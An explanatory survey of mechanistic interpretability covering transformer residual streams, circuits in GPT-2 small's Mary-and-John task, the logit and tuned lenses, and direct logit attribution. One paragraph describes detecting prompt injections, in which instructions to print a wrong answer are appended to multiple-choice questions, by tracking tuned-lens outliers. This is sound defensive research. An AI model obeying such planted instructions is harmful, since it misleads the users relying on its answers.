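# From the logit lens to circuits: how researchers trace a language model's behaviour to its parts

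## What a transformer computes and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out which parts of the network produce a given output, and through what calculations. Much of this research concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. Anyone who has a transformer's files can read every number stored in it and record every intermediate result it computes. But the stored numbers come from training, with no documentation of what they do, and large models have billions of them.

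Much of the early progress came from small models and narrow tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The text mentions two people, and the right answer is "Mary", the one who isn't giving the drink. GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than anything in commercial use now, but it handles this task reliably and has only twelve layers.

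### From words to vectors

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Most include the space in front of the word, so "Mary" with a leading space and "Mary" without one are different tokens. The example sentence has fourteen tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma. Rarer words take up several tokens, which complicates experiments, so Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

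The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the sentence, so the two occurrences of "John", at positions 4 and 10, start with the same embedding but different position vectors.

There are now fourteen vectors, one per token, and the rest of the computation adds to them. Most later work uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. A part of the model "reads" the stream when it takes the vector as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output to the vector. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has twelve attention heads followed by one MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron", an older name for a simple neural network).

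Attention heads move information between positions. At each position i, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the streams at those positions and passes it through two fixed matrices:

head output at i = Σ over j ≤ i of (weight on j) × x_j × W_V × W_O

Here x_j is the stream at position j. The matrix W_V reduces its 768 numbers to 64, and W_O expands those 64 back to 768, so a head can copy only a small part of what the stream holds. If a head at the last "to" puts nearly all its weight on position 2, it copies some of what the stream holds at "Mary" into the stream at "to". A head's QK matrix determines its weights, and its OV matrix separately determines what it copies. The weights can be misleading. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example from the widely used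 software library TransformerLens, points out that a large weight on a token shows only that information came from that position. By the middle of the model, the stream at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence and little about the full stop itself.

An MLP layer works at one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a fixed curved function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. The curved function gives MLP layers much of their power but also makes them hard to analyse, because one can't work out what a layer does by multiplying its two matrices together. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their toy models and called this a major weakness of their work.

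In the example, the model makes its prediction from the stream at the last position, which starts with only the word "to" and its position number. At least one attention head must bring information about "Mary" there, because an MLP layer can read only its own position.

### The stream as a sum

Within a layer the updates run as follows:

x_mid = x + (outputs of the layer's heads)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the layer's MLP)

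Nothing ever overwrites the stream. Follow the additions through to the last layer and the final vector at any position is

x_final = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

For GPT-2 small that is 157 terms, leaving aside some constants: one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLP layers. The split into heads is exact. The original description of attention joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which obscures each head's separate contribution. Elhage and colleagues noted that cutting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives the same output.

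Almost every method in this field depends on that sum. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so if a matrix turns x_final into a prediction, the same matrix can be applied to each of the 157 terms separately, and the results add up to the full prediction. It can also be applied to a partial sum, such as the stream at layer 6. Since each head's output is a separate term, an experimenter can remove it, or replace it with the same head's output for another sentence, and see what changes downstream. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this as the property that interpretability of trained transformers generally depends on, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same two update rules for current models.

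The terms in the sum depend on one another. A head in layer 9 reads a stream that contains everything layers 1 to 8 wrote, and it would have written something else if that input had been different. The sum therefore shows exactly what each part wrote, but it doesn't explain why.

The stream encodes information as directions, meaning particular combinations of its 768 numbers, and there is no reason to expect these to line up with single entries. Elhage and colleagues observed that if you rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically. The stream also has to carry the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons free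 space for later layers by writing the negative of what they read.

### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has a column of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's column, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. GPT-2 reuses its embedding vectors as these columns, which Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* confirms by comparing the two sets of weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

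TransformerLens prints the result for a slightly different sentence, in which the friends appear in the other order and John gives a bottle of milk. The token "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. The next three tokens are "the" at 15.38, "John" at 15.35 and "them" at 15.25, each with a probability between 4% and 5%.

Researchers mostly measure performance on this task by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Here it is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74. Under the softmax, this makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John", since e to the power 2.74 is about 15. A single logit can't be interpreted on its own, because adding the same constant to all 50,257 logits leaves every probability unchanged. The probability of "Mary" is meaningful, but it also depends on how much probability goes to words that aren't names, such as "the" or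 "them". The logit difference isolates the choice between the two people. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name's probability was only 49% on average.

The logit difference can be biased towards one name. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" is 4.28 when Mary is the giver and −2.74 when John is. The sign flips, as it should, but the sizes differ, partly because a constant in the final normalisation adds about 1 to John's logit relative to Mary's in every sentence. Experimenters therefore run each sentence twice, with the roles swapped, and average the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's, which cancels the constant.

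Normalisation also causes the one real difficulty for the sum. The version in GPT-2, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each. All of that is linear except the division. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so if one head's output doubled, every other term's share of the logits would shift a little too. The usual remedy is to record the divisor from the actual run and treat it as fixed. The logit difference then splits exactly:

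logit difference = Σ over terms of (term · (u_Mary − u_John)) / divisor + a constant

where u_Mary and u_John are the two columns of W_U, with the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean folded in. On eight test sentences TransformerLens computed the average logit difference in this way from the final stream and got 3.552, the same as the model's own output. That shows the bookkeeping is right for a run as it happened. It can't show what would happen if a term changed, since the divisor would change with it.

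Many recent models use a simpler step, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which works with the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models, treats RMSNorm as roughly a plain rescaling and leaves it out of its scores, an approximation that it says needs an empirical check. Some newer designs depart further by using hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones that mix as they pass through the model. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

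### Circuits

In a hand-built mechanism for the Mary and John task, a single head at the last "to" that looks back at names would not be enough. According to TransformerLens, a head that puts a weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns produces the same output as a head that puts 0.6 on one John, so the output doesn't show whether John was repeated. The repetition is much easier to detect at position 10, where the second "John" stands, because a head there only has to check whether the same token came earlier. Another head then has to move the result to the last "to". The task therefore seems to need at least two parts, with the second reading what the first wrote.

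That is a small circuit. A model can be described as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers, together with the embedding at one end and the logits at the other. An edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first is part of the input of the second. A circuit is a subgraph that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Because the residual stream carries every component's output forward, each component has a possible edge to every later one, which makes 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small. Circuit researchers hope that only a few of them matter much for any one task. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, concedes that "circuit" is a fairly fuzzy term. Nearly every component contributes something to nearly every output, so deciding which ones are "responsible" for a behaviour means choosing how small a contribution to ignore.

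The idea of a circuit comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that its basic units are features, meaning single neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. In their circuits, the nodes are features and the edges are the weights between features in neighbouring layers. One circuit detects cars by combining earlier features, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of the image patch and for wheels in the lower part. Early work on language models kept the term "circuit" but used whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. These are coarser units, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, but they were more practical at the time. Heads are already separate units with visible attention weights, while Elhage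 and colleagues found the neurons of language models much harder to interpret. Researchers returned to circuits made of features in 2024, after learning to extract features from language models by other means.

Since 2020, researchers studying language models have pursued three questions: what the residual stream contains at a given layer and position, which component wrote it there, and what that component read in order to write it. Because the stream is a sum of what the components write, the first two are fairly easy to answer, at least for content that already points towards an output token, which the unembedding can translate into token scores. The third is harder because researchers have to trace the answer back through attention weights and MLP neurons, whose response to a sum can't be neatly split into responses to its parts. This usually takes an experiment on the running model.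 Researchers began with the first question, and their first tool for it, the logit lens of 2020, needed only the model's own unembedding, applied before the last layer.

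## 2020 to 2023: reading predictions from the middle layers

In August 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about the middle layers of GPT-2. The idea was to apply GPT-2's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax to the stream after an earlier layer:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the stream after layer l. nostalgebraist named this method the logit lens, and it needs no training. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the result is what the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

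### GPT-2 under the lens

The post mostly discusses the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. nostalgebraist gave it part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the lens's top token at each position for every second layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. After "an aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", the correct completion. After "175", it gave "million" and then settled on a comma, though the text continued with "billion". Some positions skipped a stage. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer was usually among the leading candidates, even if it was not yet first.

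The input tokens behaved more strangely. Because GPT-2's unembedding reuses the embedding vectors, the lens turns a token's embedding back into that token. nostalgebraist expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead the input token seemed to vanish after the very first layer. The main evidence was the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

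KL(p ‖ q) = Σ over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p makes likely. By this measure, the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input. Another reader objected that KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) are different numbers, so KL isn't a distance and the result depends on whether you measure from the input or the output. nostalgebraist measured again from the input and found a much smaller jump. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so the stream retained some trace of them.

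The post also tests copying with a prompt that contains "when people say plasma" and, a sentence later, "when people say" again. GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma", but the lens ranks the word near the top only in the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the prompt already contains the answer. In follow-up plots, the stream at the first "plasma" preserved that token strikingly well. Nostalgebraist suggests that early layers may preserve rare tokens so that later layers can retrieve them. But "G" and "PT", which should have behaved the same way, did not.

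A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and still be unreadable through the lens, if each layer began by rotating the stream into new coordinates. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model, though neither is a guarantee. First, layers only add to the stream, so they can easily learn to leave it alone, and the coordinates tend to stay the same from layer to layer. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. According to the post, the lens still shows only some of what is going on, because the stream presumably holds information that token scores can't express.

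### Where the lens fails

By May 2021 nostalgebraist had tried the lens on other models and found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Running the model's own last layer before the unembedding helped somewhat. But in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) still got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where in more than half the layers its top token was often the *input* token. So at an early layer the lens may show a guess at the next word in GPT-2 but the current word in BLOOM, and its output alone doesn't indicate which one it is.

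The lens's output can be biased even when it is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. The two averages should match if the lens tracks a belief that later layers update on new evidence, because a rational belief doesn't move in a predictable direction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. A difference of 4 bits means the lens gives tokens, in a weighted geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they get at the output. By the same measure, a model with 160 million parameters differs from a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family by only 0.0068 bits.

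The lens still works poorly on the early layers of newer models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) ran it on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, with five kinds of prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of". The lens's top token was never the right answer in layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how multilingual models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers because the lens is unreliable in earlier ones.

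### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The outputs of later layers don't average to zero, so a lens that leaves them out also leaves out a constant that the model depends on. The coordinates also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for instance, two dimensions with enormous variance appear at layer 4, and even without them, streams look less alike the more layers lie between them. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

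tuned lens at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Belrose and colleagues call each pair a translator. Training starts from the identity, where the tuned lens equals the logit lens, and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output. The model doesn't change. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so a translator that learned facts about language that the model lacks would not reduce its loss by doing so. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

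On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and consistently lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. Unlike the logit lens, it gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A translator trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, with only modestly worse predictions. The more alike the two layers' streams were, the less the predictions worsened (a rank correlation of −0.78), which suggests that much of what a translator learns is a change of coordinates.

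The tuned lens can also help detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input. Belrose and colleagues took multiple-choice questions, appended an order to print a wrong answer, recorded how the tuned lens's probabilities for each answer changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and looked for outliers. On five of nine tasks this separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and mostly better than the same method with the logit lens. A simpler detector, which uses no lens and measures how unusual the middle layer's stream is, did just as well on those five tasks and clearly better on two others.

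### Iterative inference

Belrose and colleagues see these results as support for iterative inference, the view that each layer makes a small improvement to a running prediction. The idea comes from a 2017 analysis of image classifiers by Jastrzębski and colleagues. If L is the loss, meaning the penalty for a bad prediction, and F_j is what layer j adds to the stream h_j, then a first-order expansion gives

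L(final stream) ≈ L(stream at layer i) + Σ over j ≥ i of F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j

The gradient ∂L/∂h_j points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, and so pushes each layer's output to point against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's output did so at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were far larger than chance would produce in eight million dimensions. Deleting any single layer except the first barely hurt the model's predictions. The larger effect of deleting the first layer fits the jump nostalgebraist saw after it.

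The view that later layers refine a guess holds on average over ordinary text, but individual prompts can depart from it. "Plasma", for example, appeared almost all at once. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, found another exception when they gave several families of models short stories about relatives, ending in phrases like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Under the logit lens, words for family relations became very likely about two-thirds of the way through every model, then less likely in the final layers of almost all of them. On the longest stories, one reasoning model ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at a middle layer but 10% of the time at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may partly be because they didn't use the prompt format intended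 for the model.

### The case against training a lens

Suppose the stream at layer 10 holds "France", and layer 15 uses that to look up "Paris". A translator for layer 10 learns to match the final output, so training will favour a matrix that turns the directions for countries into those for their capitals, if one exists. The lens would then show "Paris" at layer 10, five layers before the model has computed it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that the learned map may hide intermediate steps behind something close to the final answer, and they cite evidence from the researchers who introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for a similar reason. They wanted to know how close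 each layer's stream was to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what it would become after further processing.

Belrose and colleagues ran causal tests, but these don't settle this question. They searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens's output, then removed each one from the running model by setting it to its average value. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also most affected the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none affected the lens alone. This is good evidence that the translator doesn't depend on accidental patterns. But a lens that skipped ahead from "France" to "Paris" would pass too, since removing the "France" direction would change both its output and the model's. A second test, which compared how the two outputs changed, has the same weakness because it uses the model's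 final output, which a lens that skips ahead would resemble.

The logit lens can miss information that is already present in the middle layers. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a transformer whose units each detect something one can name. What those units write in the middle layers can't be read with the plain unembedding, but a tuned lens shows the computation behind a completion several layers earlier. How far this carries over to ordinary models is uncertain. In Billa's experiments, answers first appeared two to five layers earlier with a tuned lens. However, *LatentLens* (2026) found that for image tokens in models that handle images, a tuned lens did worse than the logit lens in three of four models and improved on it by 1.8 percentage points at best.

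More powerful decoders make the problem worse. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the stream before the unembedding. Given "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it recovered "Thursday" from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the logit lens didn't recover the answer on such prompts until layer 18. Billa takes the gap as a sign that the answer is present early in nonlinear form. But a network trained on enough examples could work out "Thursday" from "Wednesday" by itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that a complex enough decoder may compute the answer instead of finding it. An affine map can do much less of that computation, and the logit lens can't do it at all because it has nothing to train. The logit lens is therefore the safer tool for claiming that something is present at a layer, but a poor one for claiming that it is absent.

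### Decodable and used

The lenses above show what someone could read from the stream, but not whether later layers use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this distinction one of its principles and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes as expected. Papers that use lenses now routinely include this warning. *The Latin Substrate* treats its own readings as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that what the model relies on may never rank first.

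Lenses are still widely used because they take little compute and often turn up something worth testing. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applied the logit lens to speech models that listen while they talk. When a user asking for pros and cons had only reached the word "and", the middle layers already decoded to "con" and "cons". In 2023, Sakarvadia and colleagues also trained a lens for the outputs of single attention heads, and Pal and colleagues trained one that predicts tokens beyond the next one from the residual stream at a single position. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues made training efficient enough to produce 482 lenses for a model with 70 billion parameters, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP layers.

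Pettyjohn and colleagues also showed that what a lens can read in a model can be a poor guide to what the model uses. In a model with eight billion parameters, they ranked types of location by how much toxic language the lenses found there, and by how much intervening there reduced the toxicity of the model's text. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.43. The lenses found the least toxicity in the outputs of MLP layers, yet changing those outputs made the text less toxic than intervening anywhere else. The lenses found a lot of toxicity at the inputs of the same layers, but intervening there made the text more toxic.

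Lens readings can sometimes predict how well steering will work. Steering is a common way to influence a model by adding a vector to the stream to push the output towards some concept. Billa found that the logit lens's best accuracy on a concept predicted steering success, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This makes sense because this kind of steering works best when the added vector already points towards the right output tokens, and the lens measures how well a concept lines up with them. However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that in ten of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked even though neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens revealed the answer at any layer. So a model may be able to use information that these lenses don't reveal.

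In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly, on a task that gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow one at a time. In one of the two designs, the logit lens found the correct intermediate entity at the answer position in every pass, even on lists longer than any in training. When the researchers swapped in the state from another example, the model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity, which shows that later passes use the entity the lens found.

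They then took a relation that the model was about to use and replaced its state with its state from two passes later, after the model had used it. At a late position in long lists, accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding one fixed direction, the average difference between "about to be used" and "already used", restored it to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction is the same for all relations, so the information identifying this relation must still have been in the stream, and the model had only stopped using it.

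Even when a reading reflects what the model uses, it leaves out most of the mechanism. A lens compares the stream before and after a layer, but each layer of GPT-2 small adds thirteen separate outputs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which looks for the point at which models suppress a correct count of the letters in a word, takes a second reading between attention and the MLP. That narrows the change to half a layer, but the attention half still combines the outputs of all the heads. In the "plasma" example, the lens shows that the word rises in the last layers at the final position. Some head must have brought it there from earlier in the text, but the lens doesn't show which one, or what in the stream made that head attend to "plasma". Because the stream is a sum, researchers could at least investigate which head was responsible by putting each component's output through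 the unembedding separately.

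## 2021: dividing a prediction among attention heads and MLP layers

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook to *interpreting GPT* with separate analyses of the attention and MLP halves of each layer. That December Elhage and colleagues gave the general account, using the same linear structure as the lens. They multiplied the output of each head or neuron by the unembedding to see what it adds to each logit, which they found more natural than treating the residual stream as the fundamental object to study. Researchers now call this method direct logit attribution.

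### A toy case

Suppose a model has a residual stream of only two numbers, one layer with two attention heads (A and B) and an MLP, and no normalisation. Subtracting the wrong answer's column of the unembedding from the right answer's column gives the answer direction, which we'll suppose is (1, 2). Any vector added to the stream changes the logit difference by its dot product with this direction, which here is the vector's first number plus twice its second.

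| Component | Output | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head A | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Head B | (0, −0.5) | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Attribution gives the individual contributions that add up to the lens's running totals. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so the lens can't be read between A and B, as the table might suggest. Its reading would go from 1.0 to 3.0, which shows that the attention layer adds 2.0 but not that one head added 3.0 and the other subtracted 1.0. The order of A and B in the table is arbitrary. With B first, the running totals would be 1.0, 0.0, 3.0 and 3.5, but the contributions would be the same.

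An output's contribution depends on its direction as well as its size. If head B had written (2, −1), a longer vector than any in the table, its contribution would have been 2 − 2 = 0.

### The same sum in a full model

A real transformer has more terms than the toy, and its normalisation divides the final stream by a number s. With s fixed at its value from the actual run, the scores still add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant. The direct logit attribution of component c is then

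attribution(c) = output_c · (W_U[right] − W_U[wrong]) / s

The difference in brackets is the answer direction, which includes the rest of the normalisation. A single run of the model produces every output, so scoring all 157 terms of GPT-2 small takes little more computation than making one prediction.

In the Mary and John sentence, the embedding at the last "to" is the same whoever gives the drink, so the embedding's term can express only a fixed preference for one name. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path from embedding to unembedding can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any effect of the earlier words on the choice between Mary and John must therefore appear in the scores of the heads and MLP layers.

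A head's score can be split further into one part for each token it attended to, because its output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, plus a constant, so each neuron has a score too. Elhage and colleagues plotted one head's contribution to the logit of each actual next token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They showed the head's attention weights alongside, so readers could see where it attended and whether that helped the prediction.

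### Holding the normalisation scale fixed

Adding RMSNorm to the toy model shows how treating s as fixed can mislead. The final stream is (1.5, 1), its root mean square s is about 1.27, and the logit difference becomes 3.5 / 1.27, or about 2.75. The MLP's attribution is 0.5 / 1.27, or about +0.39. Without the MLP, however, the stream is (1, 1), s is 1, and the logit difference is 3.0. So removing the MLP raises the logit difference by about 0.25, even though its attribution is positive. The MLP's output points partly towards the right answer, but it also lengthens the stream, which increases s and shrinks every other contribution.

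A two-number stream exaggerates the problem, since each component makes up a large share of it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small. For each attention head they compared the attribution with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output c from the final stream r and normalised again:

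attribution(c) = (c / s) · W_U

direct effect(c) = norm(r) · W_U − norm(r − c) · W_U

They used the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average the two quantities differed by 49% of the typical size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

They then repeated the measurement on a version of GPT-2 small without the division. They made this version by replacing the standard deviation in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and training the model a little more after each replacement. The error fell to zero, as it must mathematically. The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. For the largest, it raised the loss by about 0.03 on text similar to the training data, so the division contributes little to GPT-2's predictions after training.

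An average error of 49% sounds bad for a method that people use to rank heads, but it probably overstates the problem for logit differences. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

direct effect − attribution = (r − c) · W_U × (1/s − 1/s′)

where s′ is the divisor without the head. The error is proportional to what all the *other* components contribute. In the earlier example "Mary" had a logit of 18.09, only 2.74 above "John". If removing a head changed the divisor by 1%, the error would be about 0.18 for Mary's logit but 0.03 for the logit difference. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits. Within one run, moreover, s divides every score by the same number, so it can't change which head scores highest. It matters when someone takes a score to be the amount the logit would change if the head's output were gone.

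Some neurons affect the prediction almost entirely through s. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer whose output weights are large but barely affect any logit directly. GPT-2 small's unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. These "entropy neurons" write almost exclusively into those dimensions, so their attribution is close to zero for every token. But their output still lengthens the stream and increases s, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

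To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average value, first letting s change and then holding it at its original value. Holding s fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Setting three of these neurons to their averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without the division.

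### Components that lower the right answer

Attribution scores can be negative as well as positive, and researchers have found components that consistently lower the right answer's logit. In the Mary and John task, for instance, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this and named them Negative Name Movers.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* looks for this kind of component in letter counting, a task that small models do badly. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The model must give the count as its next token, without first spelling out the word. The researchers wrote 10,000 such prompts, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common, and tested twelve open models with two to nine billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow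 requests. The base models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. The instruction-tuned models reached about 40%.

The models did encode the counts. For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the count from the stream, and tested it on words left out of its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for letters within single tokens, but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information never reaches that point. The researchers swapped activations between prompts to look for heads that carry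 the information, but found only weak effects scattered over many layers.

To see what happened to the rest, they applied the logit lens before and after each attention and MLP step and tracked the probability of the model's final answer minus that of the correct one. They averaged this gap over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP layer, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at the last MLP layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP layer. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern. They conclude that late components actively suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

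This method resembles attribution, since it looks at steps instead of running totals, but it measures probabilities, which don't add up across components as logits do. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the correct "2" a probability of 1%, and the next layer makes every digit twenty times as likely. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 20, although the layer hasn't favoured "1" over "2" and their logit difference is unchanged. Late layers may well raise all the digits together like this, because the model has to settle on answering with a digit. Choosing only prompts with wrong answers also guarantees that the wrong count ends up ahead. A probe's success shows that the count is present in the stream, but not that the model was about to give it.

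The activation swaps avoid the problem with probabilities because the researchers scored them by logit difference. They took the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt and copied it into a run on an altered version of that prompt with a different answer. This should have moved the prediction towards the original prompt's count, but it moved the prediction away from it, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. That is better evidence that a component suppresses the right answer, but it covers only one head in one model, on prompts where the model already leaned towards the right count. Direct logit attribution of the last two layers would show how much of the larger pattern comes from suppression and how much from the growing probability of digits in general.

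### Direct effects only

Even with a perfect treatment of s, attribution covers only part of what a component does. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives a short derivation. Let a be a head's output and R(a) everything that later components compute, which depends on a. Leaving normalisation aside,

logits = W_U · (a + R(a)) = W_U · a + W_U · R(a)

Attribution computes the first term, the head's direct effect. The second term contains the head's indirect effect, along with everything the later components would have written anyway. To separate them, one has to change a, rerun the rest of the model and measure how R changes. Attribution doesn't run this experiment, and later components might behave differently without the head, sometimes even compensating for its absence.

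A large score can therefore belong to a head that contributes nothing to the prediction. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found one in a small four-layer model. They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points. The output of one head in the first layer stayed almost intact through the second layer. Then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote roughly its negative, which removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure stopped, so they were responding to that output rather than writing its negative by coincidence.

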